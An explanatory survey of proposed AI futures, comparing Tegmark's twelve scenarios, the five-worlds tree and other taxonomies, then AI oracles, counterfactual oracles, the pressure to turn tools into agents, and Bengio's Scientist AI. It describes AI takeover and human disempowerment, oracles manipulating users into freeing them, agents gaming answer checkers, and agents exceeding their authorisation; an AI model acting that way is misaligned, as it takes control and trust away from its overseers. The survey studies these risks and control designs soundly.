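# Imagined AI futures: the scenarios people have proposed and how seriously each is taken

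## The lists of AI futures and the two questions that sort them

An AI scenario describes what the world might look like once AI has become far more capable than people, or once people have stopped that from happening. The idea behind most scenarios dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine good enough at designing machines would improve itself. The improved version would do the same, and the process would soon leave human ability far behind. The end point is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Writers have disagreed ever since about what would follow, and some have listed the possibilities. These lists don't show how likely each scenario is unless someone assigns probabilities, which several of the people behind the best-known lists declined to do.

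Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the most widely repeated list. A chapter of his book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve "aftermath scenarios", and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, boiled each of them down to a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The twelve are:

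- Libertarian utopia: humans, cyborgs (people with machine parts), uploads (working copies of human minds run on computers) and superintelligences live together in peace because property rights hold.
- Benevolent dictator: an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people think this a good thing.
- Egalitarian utopia: humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace without private property, on a guaranteed income.
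- Gatekeeper: a superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another one and otherwise interferes as little as it can.
- Protector god: a nearly all-powerful AI looks after human happiness, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists.
- Enslaved god: people confine a superintelligence and draw technology and wealth from it, for good or ill depending on who they are.
- Conquerors: AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them.
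- Descendants: AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people regard the AIs as worthy children.
- Zookeeper: an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- 1984: a surveillance state under human leaders bans certain kinds of AI research for good.
- Reversion: society goes back to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish.
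- Self-destruction: humanity drives itself extinct by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, before superintelligence arrives.

In the spring of 2026, a video brought Tegmark's list to a mass audience again. Bright Shiny Objects' *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI* (2026) repeats the video's title. The list has since lost Tegmark's name and some of his scenarios. That May, a talk-show host read out twelve outcomes, which The Blaze's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) credited to MIT. They included a "boredom scenario" and an "oops scenario" that are not Tegmark's.

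Tegmark sorts his twelve scenarios by asking whether superintelligence, humans and consciousness exist in each one. If humans exist, he also asks whether they are in control, safe and happy. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *Life 3.0*, uses only three groups: peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Three groups are too few. For example, the guide puts the gatekeeper scenario under prevention because no second superintelligence appears, even though the gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence and the most powerful thing in its world.

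The conquerors and the zookeeper both come to power through a takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. An aligned AI pursues what its makers or users intend, while a misaligned AI, such as one that takes over, pursues something else. People in the zoo suffer disempowerment, which means they survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such cases by biological survival, sufficient civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. Humans in a comfortable zoo survive but lack meaningful agency. This can still count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been.

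The benevolent dictator, the protector god and the gatekeeper are singletons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world, one that no rival can overrule. A human government could also be a singleton, such as a world democracy, or the surveillance state of *1984* if it covered the whole planet.

### Five worlds, ten leaves and seven grades

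In April 2023, the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published a shorter list, *Five Worlds of AI*. It follows the model of a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds, each corresponding to a different resolution of the central unsolved problems of complexity theory and cryptography. Impagliazzo's worlds rest on mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so exactly one of them has always been the real one, though nobody knows which. The AI worlds depend on human discoveries, laws and social choices as well as on what computers can do, and humanity could move from one to another.

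The five worlds form a small decision tree. The first question is whether AI keeps improving. If progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle, which resembles the history of nuclear power. The data and computation AI needs grow so fast that people remain cheaper and more reliable for most jobs. If AI keeps improving, the second question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form. If it does, two worlds are possible, both with the same technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI amounts to another industrial revolution, people use it as a tool, and on balance it does a great deal of good. In AI-Dystopia, it increases surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and removes people's ability to refuse orders. Aaronson and Barak concede that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

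On the remaining branch, civilisation does not recognisably continue. AIs no longer need human data, hardware or energy to grow stronger, and they act in the world as agents with goals. They may treat people as benevolent gods would (Singularia), or they may be hostile or indifferent enough to cause human extinction (Paperclipalypse, named after the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips). One reader commented on the post that much of the debate over AI safety follows this tree, with one camp arguing over whether to expect Futurama or AI-Dystopia, another arguing over Singularia or Paperclipalypse, and each treating the earlier questions as settled.

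The tree was also meant to show how the role of regulation differs between worlds. Regulation matters little if AI fizzles. In Futurama, it would mostly use antitrust law and open science to spread access to AI and prevent a slide into dystopia. In Singularia it would be unnecessary, and in Paperclipalypse anything milder than a militarily enforced worldwide halt might fail. Aaronson and Barak infer that one might concentrate on the other worlds however likely Paperclipalypse is. That inference is doubtful, because by their own account a worldwide halt could work, and how much effort it deserves depends on the probability of Paperclipalypse, which they chose not to give.

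*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) uses a larger decision tree with ten outcomes. Two of them come before the question of whether superintelligence is achievable. In Misuse Doom, AI helps someone cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic, on purpose or by accident. The Butlerian Jihad, named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, is in its mild form an international agreement to stop developing AI. If superintelligence is not achievable, the outcome depends on whether lesser AI still automates nearly all work. In Enduring Complementarity it doesn't, and AI remains a complement to human labour. In Permanent Underclass it does, and people live off capital or welfare.

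For futures with superintelligence, Borretti separates intent alignment from value alignment, which the other two lists don't do. An intent-aligned AI reliably follows its operator, while a value-aligned AI follows an impersonal system of values regardless of who gives it instructions. Value alignment leads to a machine Singleton. Intent alignment leads to a World State if there is one such AI, Power Concentration if there are a few, and a MAD World if there are many. If alignment fails, the outcome is either fatal (Classic Doom) or survivable, as in Orion's Arm, where the AIs mostly leave people alone and go to another star.

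In an October 2022 post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that warns of extinction from AI, instead graded futures by how good they are, without saying what happens in them. His colleague Rob Bensinger expanded the post from an earlier draft. A "strong utopia" realises at least 95% of the value the future could have held. A "weak utopia" falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable part of the universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. A "pretty good" future is worse than a weak utopia but at least as good as one filled with lives like those of a fairly happy person in 2022. The next two grades are no worse than an empty universe. "Conscious meh" contains plenty of experience, and "unconscious meh" contains little or none. A "weak dystopia" is worse than an empty universe, and a "strong dystopia" is about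 as bad as physics permits.

Although a universe of paperclips is the worst of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, the scale ranks it fifth of seven, as an "unconscious meh", above any future that contains more misery than good. Soares used the grades to state rough probabilities, which he admitted were unstable, for four starting points: humans with a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want, humans who never build one, aliens who have solved the same problem, and misaligned AI. A drawback of the scale is that two people can agree on every event in a future and still grade it differently. The five worlds have the same problem. One commenter objected that Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in the wrong respect, because what mattered to him was whether anyone, human or otherwise, leads an interesting and joyful life.

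### Who holds control, and whose values steer

Nearly all these entries differ in who holds control and whose values shape the result. Control is the power to decide what happens and to reverse it, and it can belong to people in general, a few people, AIs, or no one.

The definition includes the ability to reverse an outcome because many authors think a superintelligence would take that ability away. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that says anyone who activates a superintelligence before solving alignment could never regain control over it or change its goals. People have lost control of an outcome if they can't undo it, even if they chose it freely.

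The two questions need separate answers. Under a benevolent dictator, for example, AIs hold control but human welfare guides their decisions. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* includes a "semi-aligned" future in which a few centralised firms control the AI and society at large sets its values. It ranks this future low, partly because only humans benefit and factory farming may continue. Alignment also leaves open whose intentions an AI carries out. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, expects that successful alignment would leave a handful of people, or perhaps one person, in effective command of the world's only army of superintelligences.

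Sorted by both questions, the families of scenarios come out as follows.

| Family | Names in the lists | Who holds control | Whose values steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only answers or obeys | Enslaved god; also the oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, with no power to act | Whoever directs the AI: people in general or a few | The directors' |
| AI that rules openly and well | Benevolent dictator, Singularia, Singleton | AIs | Human welfare, or whatever values the makers built in |
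| AI that protects in secret | Protector god | AIs, though people believe they do | Human happiness, as the AI understands it |
| AI that only blocks rivals | Gatekeeper | An AI on that one matter, people on the rest | The makers' on that matter, people's own otherwise |
| Shared economy with superintelligence | Libertarian utopia | No one overall; each owner controls their own property | Each owner's, human or machine |
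| Shared economy without it | Egalitarian utopia | People in general, cyborgs and uploads included | Broadly shared human values |
| AI as an ordinary technology | AI-Fizzle, Futurama, Enduring Complementarity | People in general, through today's institutions | Mixed, as today |
| AI that enriches a few | AI-Dystopia, Permanent Underclass | A few people | The owners' |
| Extinction by AI | Conquerors, Paperclipalypse, Classic Doom | AIs | The AIs' own |
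| Extinction through misuse or accident | Misuse Doom | No one, once the harm spreads | No one's, or briefly one attacker's |
| Humans kept alive | Zookeeper | AIs | The AIs' own |
| AIs that go their own way | Orion's Arm | AIs in their region of space, people in theirs | Each side's own |
| Permanent authoritarian rule | 1984, World State, Power Concentration | A few people | The rulers' |
| Many rival operators | MAD World | No one overall | Each operator's |
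| Merging with machines | Cyborgs and uploads in both utopias, cyborgs under the gatekeeper | Open: it depends on who owns and runs the technology | Those of the altered people |
| Succession | Descendants | AIs | The AIs', partly inherited from humans |
| Deliberate refusal | Reversion, Butlerian Jihad | People in general, or the states that enforce the ban | Those of the people who wanted it |
| Self-destruction without superintelligence | Self-destruction | No one | No one's |

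Some placings are arguable. Singularia could contain one AI or thousands, and a world state might answer to voters, although Borretti makes its fate depend on the character of whoever operates the AI. The table also shows each future at only one moment. Lock-in occurs when a set of rulers or values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it, and several rows, including 1984, count as disasters largely because they would last. Other futures might not last. Borretti points out that stars will shine for at least 100 trillion years, and that the values of a well-aligned singleton could drift over that time as it keeps modifying itself. He anticipates the standard reply, that a superintelligence would be clever enough to prevent this, and complains that people who say this treat superintelligence as magic, but neither side has evidence about how a mind would behave after a million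 years.

Other authors use different pairs of axes. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures (26 forms of coexistence and eight routes to takeover) by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most of the 34 involve humans giving up control, but that reflects what people have found worth imagining, not how likely those futures are. How well humans fare is also a different measure from whose values steer the future, since people can fare badly under their own values.

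A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a collection of expert views about 2040, proposed another pair of questions: whether humans can say no to AI, and whether AI can say no to humans when an order would break the law or violate rights. The second question matters for every row in which a few people rule. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse orders, and Aaronson and Barak list the loss of that check as a feature of AI-Dystopia. A perfectly obedient AI may pose the least risk of an AI takeover but be the most dangerous kind for a tyrant to have.

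### Causes, mixtures and the trouble with detail

The most common complaint about lists like these is that they group futures by outcome and ignore their causes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts by cause. In every future it covers, all or almost all humans die. It divides these futures by whether the deaths were intended and, if so, by whom: a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. This is more useful to anyone who wants to prevent the deaths, because a treaty between governments may restrain a state but do nothing about a lone attacker. A list with a single entry for extinction hides that difference.

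AI-Fizzle has the same defect on a smaller scale. *60+ Possible Futures*, a much longer list, gives separate entries to worlds where people are not intelligent enough to work out how to build general AI, where building it would take too much energy and material, and where it is theoretically impossible. All three would look alike to an observer for a long time, although a shortage of resources can ease, unlike a theoretical impossibility.

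The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, written for policymakers, sorts its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, rather than by outcome. The Centre admits that neither axis has a precise definition. But officials can observe both while there is still time to act, unlike an outcome such as "humans end up in a zoo". In the Plateau scenario, for example, a shortage of data slows progress, and AI agents learn to game the software that checks their answers instead of mastering their tasks.

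In *Prometheus Wired*, the critic Leonardo Impett raised a related objection to Tegmark's book, finding more in it about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and even less about their place in global capitalism. Tegmark treats the laws of physics as the only limit on what AI might do. That is a fair way to establish what is possible, but it leaves out the engineers, investors and governments whose decisions would determine which of the listed futures happens.

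Another objection is that the five worlds leave out the merging of humans with technology. In a comment on the five-worlds post, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" is probably a part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. If the same technology can belong to three of the five worlds, then at that point the tree sorts futures by how people judge them rather than by what happens in them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) had found that talk of a technological "singularity" refers to one of two very different things, either machine superintelligence or superintelligent posthumans who have merged with technology. A list without the merger omits half of that older debate. Tegmark's list has no separate entry for it,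 but cyborgs live in his two utopias and in the gatekeeper's world.

Another commenter thought the list lacked a scenario in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, in which civilisation changes fast and drastically, with good and bad so mixed that people disagree about the balance. In *MIT Professor*, a forum thread about the 2026 video, a reader replying to intercst thought Tegmark had left out the most likely future, in which AI becomes valuable and ubiquitous but never approaches godlike ability and gets bogged down in competition with other AIs. Futurama includes much of what that reader described, which suggests that it helps to read more than one list.

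Aaronson and Barak answered part of this in advance. They wrote that they were focusing on extreme cases, that the real future might be a mixture or something not on the list, and that their aim was to make assumptions explicit. Tegmark makes a similar defence. According to SuperSummary, he explores each world's advantages and drawbacks without arguing that any of them will happen. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveyed the tools people use to think about the future of AI and concluded that none predicts reliably, though they can widen the range of futures people consider. By that standard, a list fails when it omits an important possibility, so the missing cyborgs are a more serious fault than the missing probabilities.

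The last difficulty is about probability, and it applies most strongly to scenarios that tell a story. Every added step makes a story more vivid and less likely. Take a scenario with five steps, each of which has an 80% chance of happening provided the earlier ones have happened. The whole has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. A reader may nod at each step and come away thinking the story probable, when it is twice as likely to fail somewhere as to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman caught professional forecasters in this error in the early 1980s. One group of forecasters judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations, and gave the higher figure,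 although every future with both events in it is also a future with the break.

Detailed AI stories attract people. 80,000 Hours, whose video programme makes documentaries about AI risk, reports that its film about AI 2027, the month-by-month scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, passed 10 million views. The film's makers then felt that they had not addressed their central message directly, and made another video to go through the whole argument. The view count shows that a detailed story can draw an audience, but not whether it persuades them.

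Two limits of this arithmetic can make scenarios look less likely than they are. First, the 80% has to be the chance of each step given the steps before it, and the steps in a sensible story make one another more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other four then has a 95% chance, the total is about 65%. Second, most entries on these lists are groups of related stories. Ten mutually exclusive routes to the same end, at 3% each, add up to 30%, and refuting one removes only a tenth of that total.

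Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, raised this point in a comment on the five-worlds post. Aaronson and Barak had described the usual picture of Paperclipalypse as an AI with a strong but oddly specific goal, and Yudkowsky objected that this assumption was needlessly strong. An AI with thousands of different desires would be just as deadly, he wrote, if the best way to satisfy them all had no place for people. He compared the mistake to reassuring someone in a burning house that the fire was unlikely to come from one exact compass bearing. Barak replied that the post had called this a "canonical depiction" and had never claimed it was the only way, and that a thousand strong goals were much the same as one. Yudkowsky was right on the narrow point of probability, because the whole family of scenarios is more likely than the version with paperclips. The two men continued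 to disagree about whether the family is likely.

### What it means to take a scenario seriously

People can take a future seriously in at least four ways, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The plainest way to show how seriously a scenario is taken is to state its probability. Qubit reports that in the AI Futures Project's newer work, its members put the chance that misaligned AI causes literal human extinction at 10% to 30%, even though the group presents *AI 2040*, its scenario of July 2026, as a strategic exercise and not a prophecy. Such numbers are hard to compare. Globaia collected published figures for "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the chance that advanced AI ends badly, and found that people were answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will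 lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. A future in which an AI keeps humanity in a zoo counts as a "no" to the first and a "yes" to the other three. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked readers which of Tegmark's twelve scenarios they preferred, and the egalitarian utopia was a favourite in his polling, but this measures what people hope for and not how likely it is.

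A second way is to work out a mechanism. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy mainly because people in policy debates keep asking "but how?", and they suspect that many people privately find such scenarios reasonable but hesitate to raise them. A mechanism gives critics something specific to attack. It also brings back the problem of the five steps, because the more detail an author adds to a route, the less likely events are to follow it. A worked-out mechanism is therefore good evidence that an outcome is possible but weak evidence of how probable it is.

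Others want to see precursors, smaller events of the same kind that have already happened. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a group of critical AI scholars who set speculative futures aside and study surveillance, labour exploitation and bias in systems now in use. Borretti writes that Misuse Doom could probably happen today, since AI can already assist research in biology. Precursors are the strongest evidence available, but they support the early steps of a scenario far better than its outcome. For example, the existence of cameras and face recognition doesn't show that a state using them could rule for ever.

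Finally, institutions may act on a scenario, by spending money or writing rules as though it might come true. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that a society shares and builds into its institutions. They compared three manifesto-style texts, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. They conclude that such narratives present the path of AI as more or less fixed, which narrows the range of policies people consider. The study covers only one text per camp, so it offers evidence about how the stories work but can't show how they affected any law. They also draw on earlier research into AI policy documents from China, the United States, France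 and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable and disruptive. That research found a self-reinforcing effect, in which investments and promises create pressure to deliver on them.

Whether an institution acts on a scenario is a poor guide to how likely that scenario is. A government may reasonably prepare for a disaster it gives a 1% chance, and it may neglect one it privately expects. Its actions can also change the odds. Critch and Tsimerman say they describe futures in which all or nearly all humans die because they hope to make those futures impossible.

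## An AI that only answers or obeys: oracles, tools and the confined superintelligence

The most direct way to keep control of a superintelligence would be to limit what it may do without asking. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described four types of AI that differ mainly in this respect. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals.

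| Type | What it does without asking | What it leaves to people | Modest present-day counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Works out an answer | Choosing the question and acting on the answer | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Chooses the steps that fulfil a command | Each new command | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Makes plans and carries them out | Nothing, unless its makers add a check | Automated trading system |
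| Tool | Runs a calculation and displays the result | Every decision about what to do | Route planner |

According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the chapter, each type could more or less do the work of the others. People who follow an oracle's blueprint for a factory end up with the same factory a genie would have built, except that they can inspect the blueprint first. A genie ordered to end poverty has so much left to decide that it is hard to tell from a sovereign.

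Tegmark's "enslaved god" could be either an oracle that provides designs or a genie that builds things itself. In both cases, its owners rely on confinement, rather than the AI's aims, to keep them safe. A good enough tool wouldn't need to be confined, because it would have no aims that could conflict with anyone's. Much of the debate about these futures is over whether such a tool can exist and whether anyone would limit themselves to using it.

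### How an answer changes the world it predicts

An oracle looks safe because it can affect the world only through the answers it gives to a person. It might be useful even if nobody trusted it, because some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. *From Superinelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists finding such answers as a use for untrustworthy oracles.

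Forecasts are harder, because people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example with invented companies. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle made no forecast. Investors and customers respond to published forecasts, so the actual profit after a forecast is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the profit is

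0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8,

and the forecast turns out wrong because people believed it. A forecast *x* comes true only if *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5. So if the oracle's makers reward it for accuracy after publication, its best answer is 10.5. The profit then comes to exactly 10.5, of which 4.5 exists only because of the forecast.

Only one forecast can come true in that example, but some questions have several answers that could. A bank may survive if depositors expect it to and collapse if they expect a collapse, so either forecast would prove correct. A reward for accuracy doesn't favour one over the other, so whatever else leads the oracle to pick one also decides what happens to the bank. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle free to choose its phrasing has more ways to make its answers come true, and that people who ask about future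 dangers want the opposite, a self-negating prophecy. A good flood warning leads people to build a dam that prevents the flood, so an oracle rewarded for being right would lose its reward by giving that warning.

Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is to score the answer only when nobody reads it. It works as follows.

1. People ask about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
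2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it. Erasures are rare.
3. If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever sees it. The automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

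In symbols, the reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*). Here *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. One such score is −(*F* − *o*)². Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the expected outcome in a world where no one reads it. An answer that people read earns nothing, even if it manipulates them into setting the oracle free.

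*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same design with a coin toss that selects either "read mode" or "reward mode". The answer affects the world only in read mode, and the world affects the reward only in reward mode, so no path leads from the answer, through people's reactions, to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publication kept raising profits above the level it had learned to predict. For the company in the example, it would forecast a profit of 6, and the company would earn 7.8. A counterfactual oracle therefore accurately predicts what would happen if its forecast were erased, which is slightly different from what happens when people read it. The difference may grow as people rely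 on the oracle more.

The design also restricts what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the device has erased the answer, because otherwise the answer can't be scored. People also can't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's best answer would then take into account how people react to the second one's, which would restore the influence that the design removed. That would be hard to prevent in a world with many oracles and many owners. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the occasional loss of a real answer by having the erasures happen only in the world model that the AI plans with. All these versions assume that the reward actually guides the system. If training has produced some other aim, the system may still manipulate people even when it gets no reward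 for doing so.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI need not have aims. Google Maps compares routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. He thought much more capable software could work the same way. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an older reply by Yudkowsky to such proposals. He wrote that to find a good answer among all the possible ones, an AI has to direct its own thinking, gather knowledge and improve itself, all of which takes goals. People overlook this, he argued, because they don't notice their own effort when someone asks them the time. He was right that answering is a kind of search, but his reply doesn't show that searching for the most accurate description must lead to a preference about what the world should be like.

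The economic objection is stronger, because it applies even if safe tools are possible. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made it in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool needs a person to make every decision, and people are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its AI act will beat one that only lets it advise. Gwern added that acting makes an AI more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and when a problem deserves more computation, so a tool may fall behind even at answering questions. *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources at hand, the AI itself is one of those resources, and the best plan may well be to use it as an agent.

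The benefits of supervision are also hard to see. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI that checks in with a person once a day loses little time, while one that needs approval for each internal decision could become very slow. If the checks exist mainly to prevent unlikely disasters, a company will face the delays every day but usually see no benefit.

The products companies now sell support Gwern's prediction. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments for someone else, and note that a variety of them are already available. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees for practically any job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky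 and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that agents make business sense and customers want them. In Bostrom's terms, most of these products are genies, because they wait for a command and then take many steps on their own with a browser, a code editor or other software. (The industry calls this "tool use", which is unrelated to Bostrom's sense of "tool".) In 2026 some agents also went beyond what anyone had authorised them to do.

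People have not limited AI to oracles, but they still could. Three proposals describe how advanced AI might deliver most of its benefits without a general-purpose agent in charge.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out the first in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In what he called comprehensive AI services, a growing range of services would take the place of a single superintelligent agent. Each would do a bounded task, and one of those tasks would be developing new services. Drexler argued that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and does not rely on general-purpose agents. If he is right, Gwern's point about faster learning is somewhat weaker, since the learning can happen across an industry of AI systems without any of them pursuing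 long-term aims.

Drexler's model does not stop anyone from building such an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that people who can build AIs that follow instructions could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. Companies do rent out AI by the task, as Drexler pictured, but a single general model often does the work he expected many specialised services to share.

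In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts that the market favours agents and wants the law to change that. He defines artificial general intelligence by three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger comes from having all three at a high level. He calls systems without that combination "Tool AI". Examples could include a very intelligent but narrow system that designs proteins better than any human, or a capable general assistant that depends on people for each step. Companies want the combination because it could replace workers, which he estimates would be worth a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. His proposals therefore include strict liability for harm caused by systems with all three properties, protection from that liability for the makers of more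 limited systems, and legal caps on computing power.

Liability of this kind would make agents more expensive, so it at least responds to an economic objection in economic terms. But courts or regulators would have to decide how much autonomy is too much, and users can add autonomy after buying a system.

### Scientist AI

The third proposal, which has gone furthest towards a technical design, comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to speed up research, check actions proposed by other AIs, and help people build more capable AI safely. They deal with self-fulfilling forecasts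 much as Armstrong did, by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence.

They also explain how a user could turn a machine that only answers into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some goal, following its answer and reporting what happened. Preventing this would require technical safeguards, security and law.

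*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics for the part that predicts. Two features of the training matter most. First, the data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, instead of imitating it. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release, so the predictor can forecast the consequences of its own answers but isn't rewarded for bringing them about. Where several forecasts would each come true, as with the bank, code outside the AI chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

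The same code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. If the limit were a doubling, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. But a hundred permitted answers that each raised the odds by 5% would together multiply them by about 130, if the effects compounded. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the system's whole period of use, but they assume, and do not prove, that an ideal predictor would stay within it.

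Their main theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Suppose all the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by the size of their errors. *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase any group's dangerous share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that the two numbers are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is modest because the training contains no signal that points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a large network. Measuring them would be hard because sampling networks with random settings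 would turn up almost none of the accurate predictors that matter.

As of late 2026, this approach is mostly theory. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, and planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models before asking donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the mathematical safety case that July. The paper states what the data labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to later work. Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero had since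 turned to shorter-term goals because he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had thought.

TIME reported that Bengio considers the supposed need for agents a false choice. But his system could check other companies' agents instead of replacing them, which makes it easier to argue for than a ban on agents. He thinks the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, however, so someone would have to fund a second system on the scale of the best commercial ones. The economic objection then becomes a question of who would pay for it.

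### The owners' values and the machine's welfare

If the engineering succeeds and the machine does exactly what its owners ask, the outcome depends on their values, and they could even use it to seize power. Bostrom warned that people might misuse an oracle that worked as intended, and *From Superintelligence* notes that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else but little protection against the operator's own foolishness. Bengio similarly told CBS News that solving alignment would still leave people able to use very powerful AI against one another.

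Clay Farris Naff, a science writer and reader of *Superintelligence 15*, wanted an AI that could refuse a genocidal command, because a perfectly obedient one would suit a tyrant. The decisive values would then come from whoever chose which commands the AI refuses, rather than from the person giving the orders. Scientist AI also depends on such a choice, because its safeguard needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to people and describe choosing it as a very difficult question that they do not resolve.

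Owners may also have less control over a genie than they think. Bostrom suggested that a genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. *Superintelligence 15* points out that the description would have to leave out nearly everything, because the future contains far more detail than a conversation can cover. If the genie has misunderstood what its owner cares about, it won't know which details to mention. The preview helps only when the genie suspects that something might matter but isn't sure.

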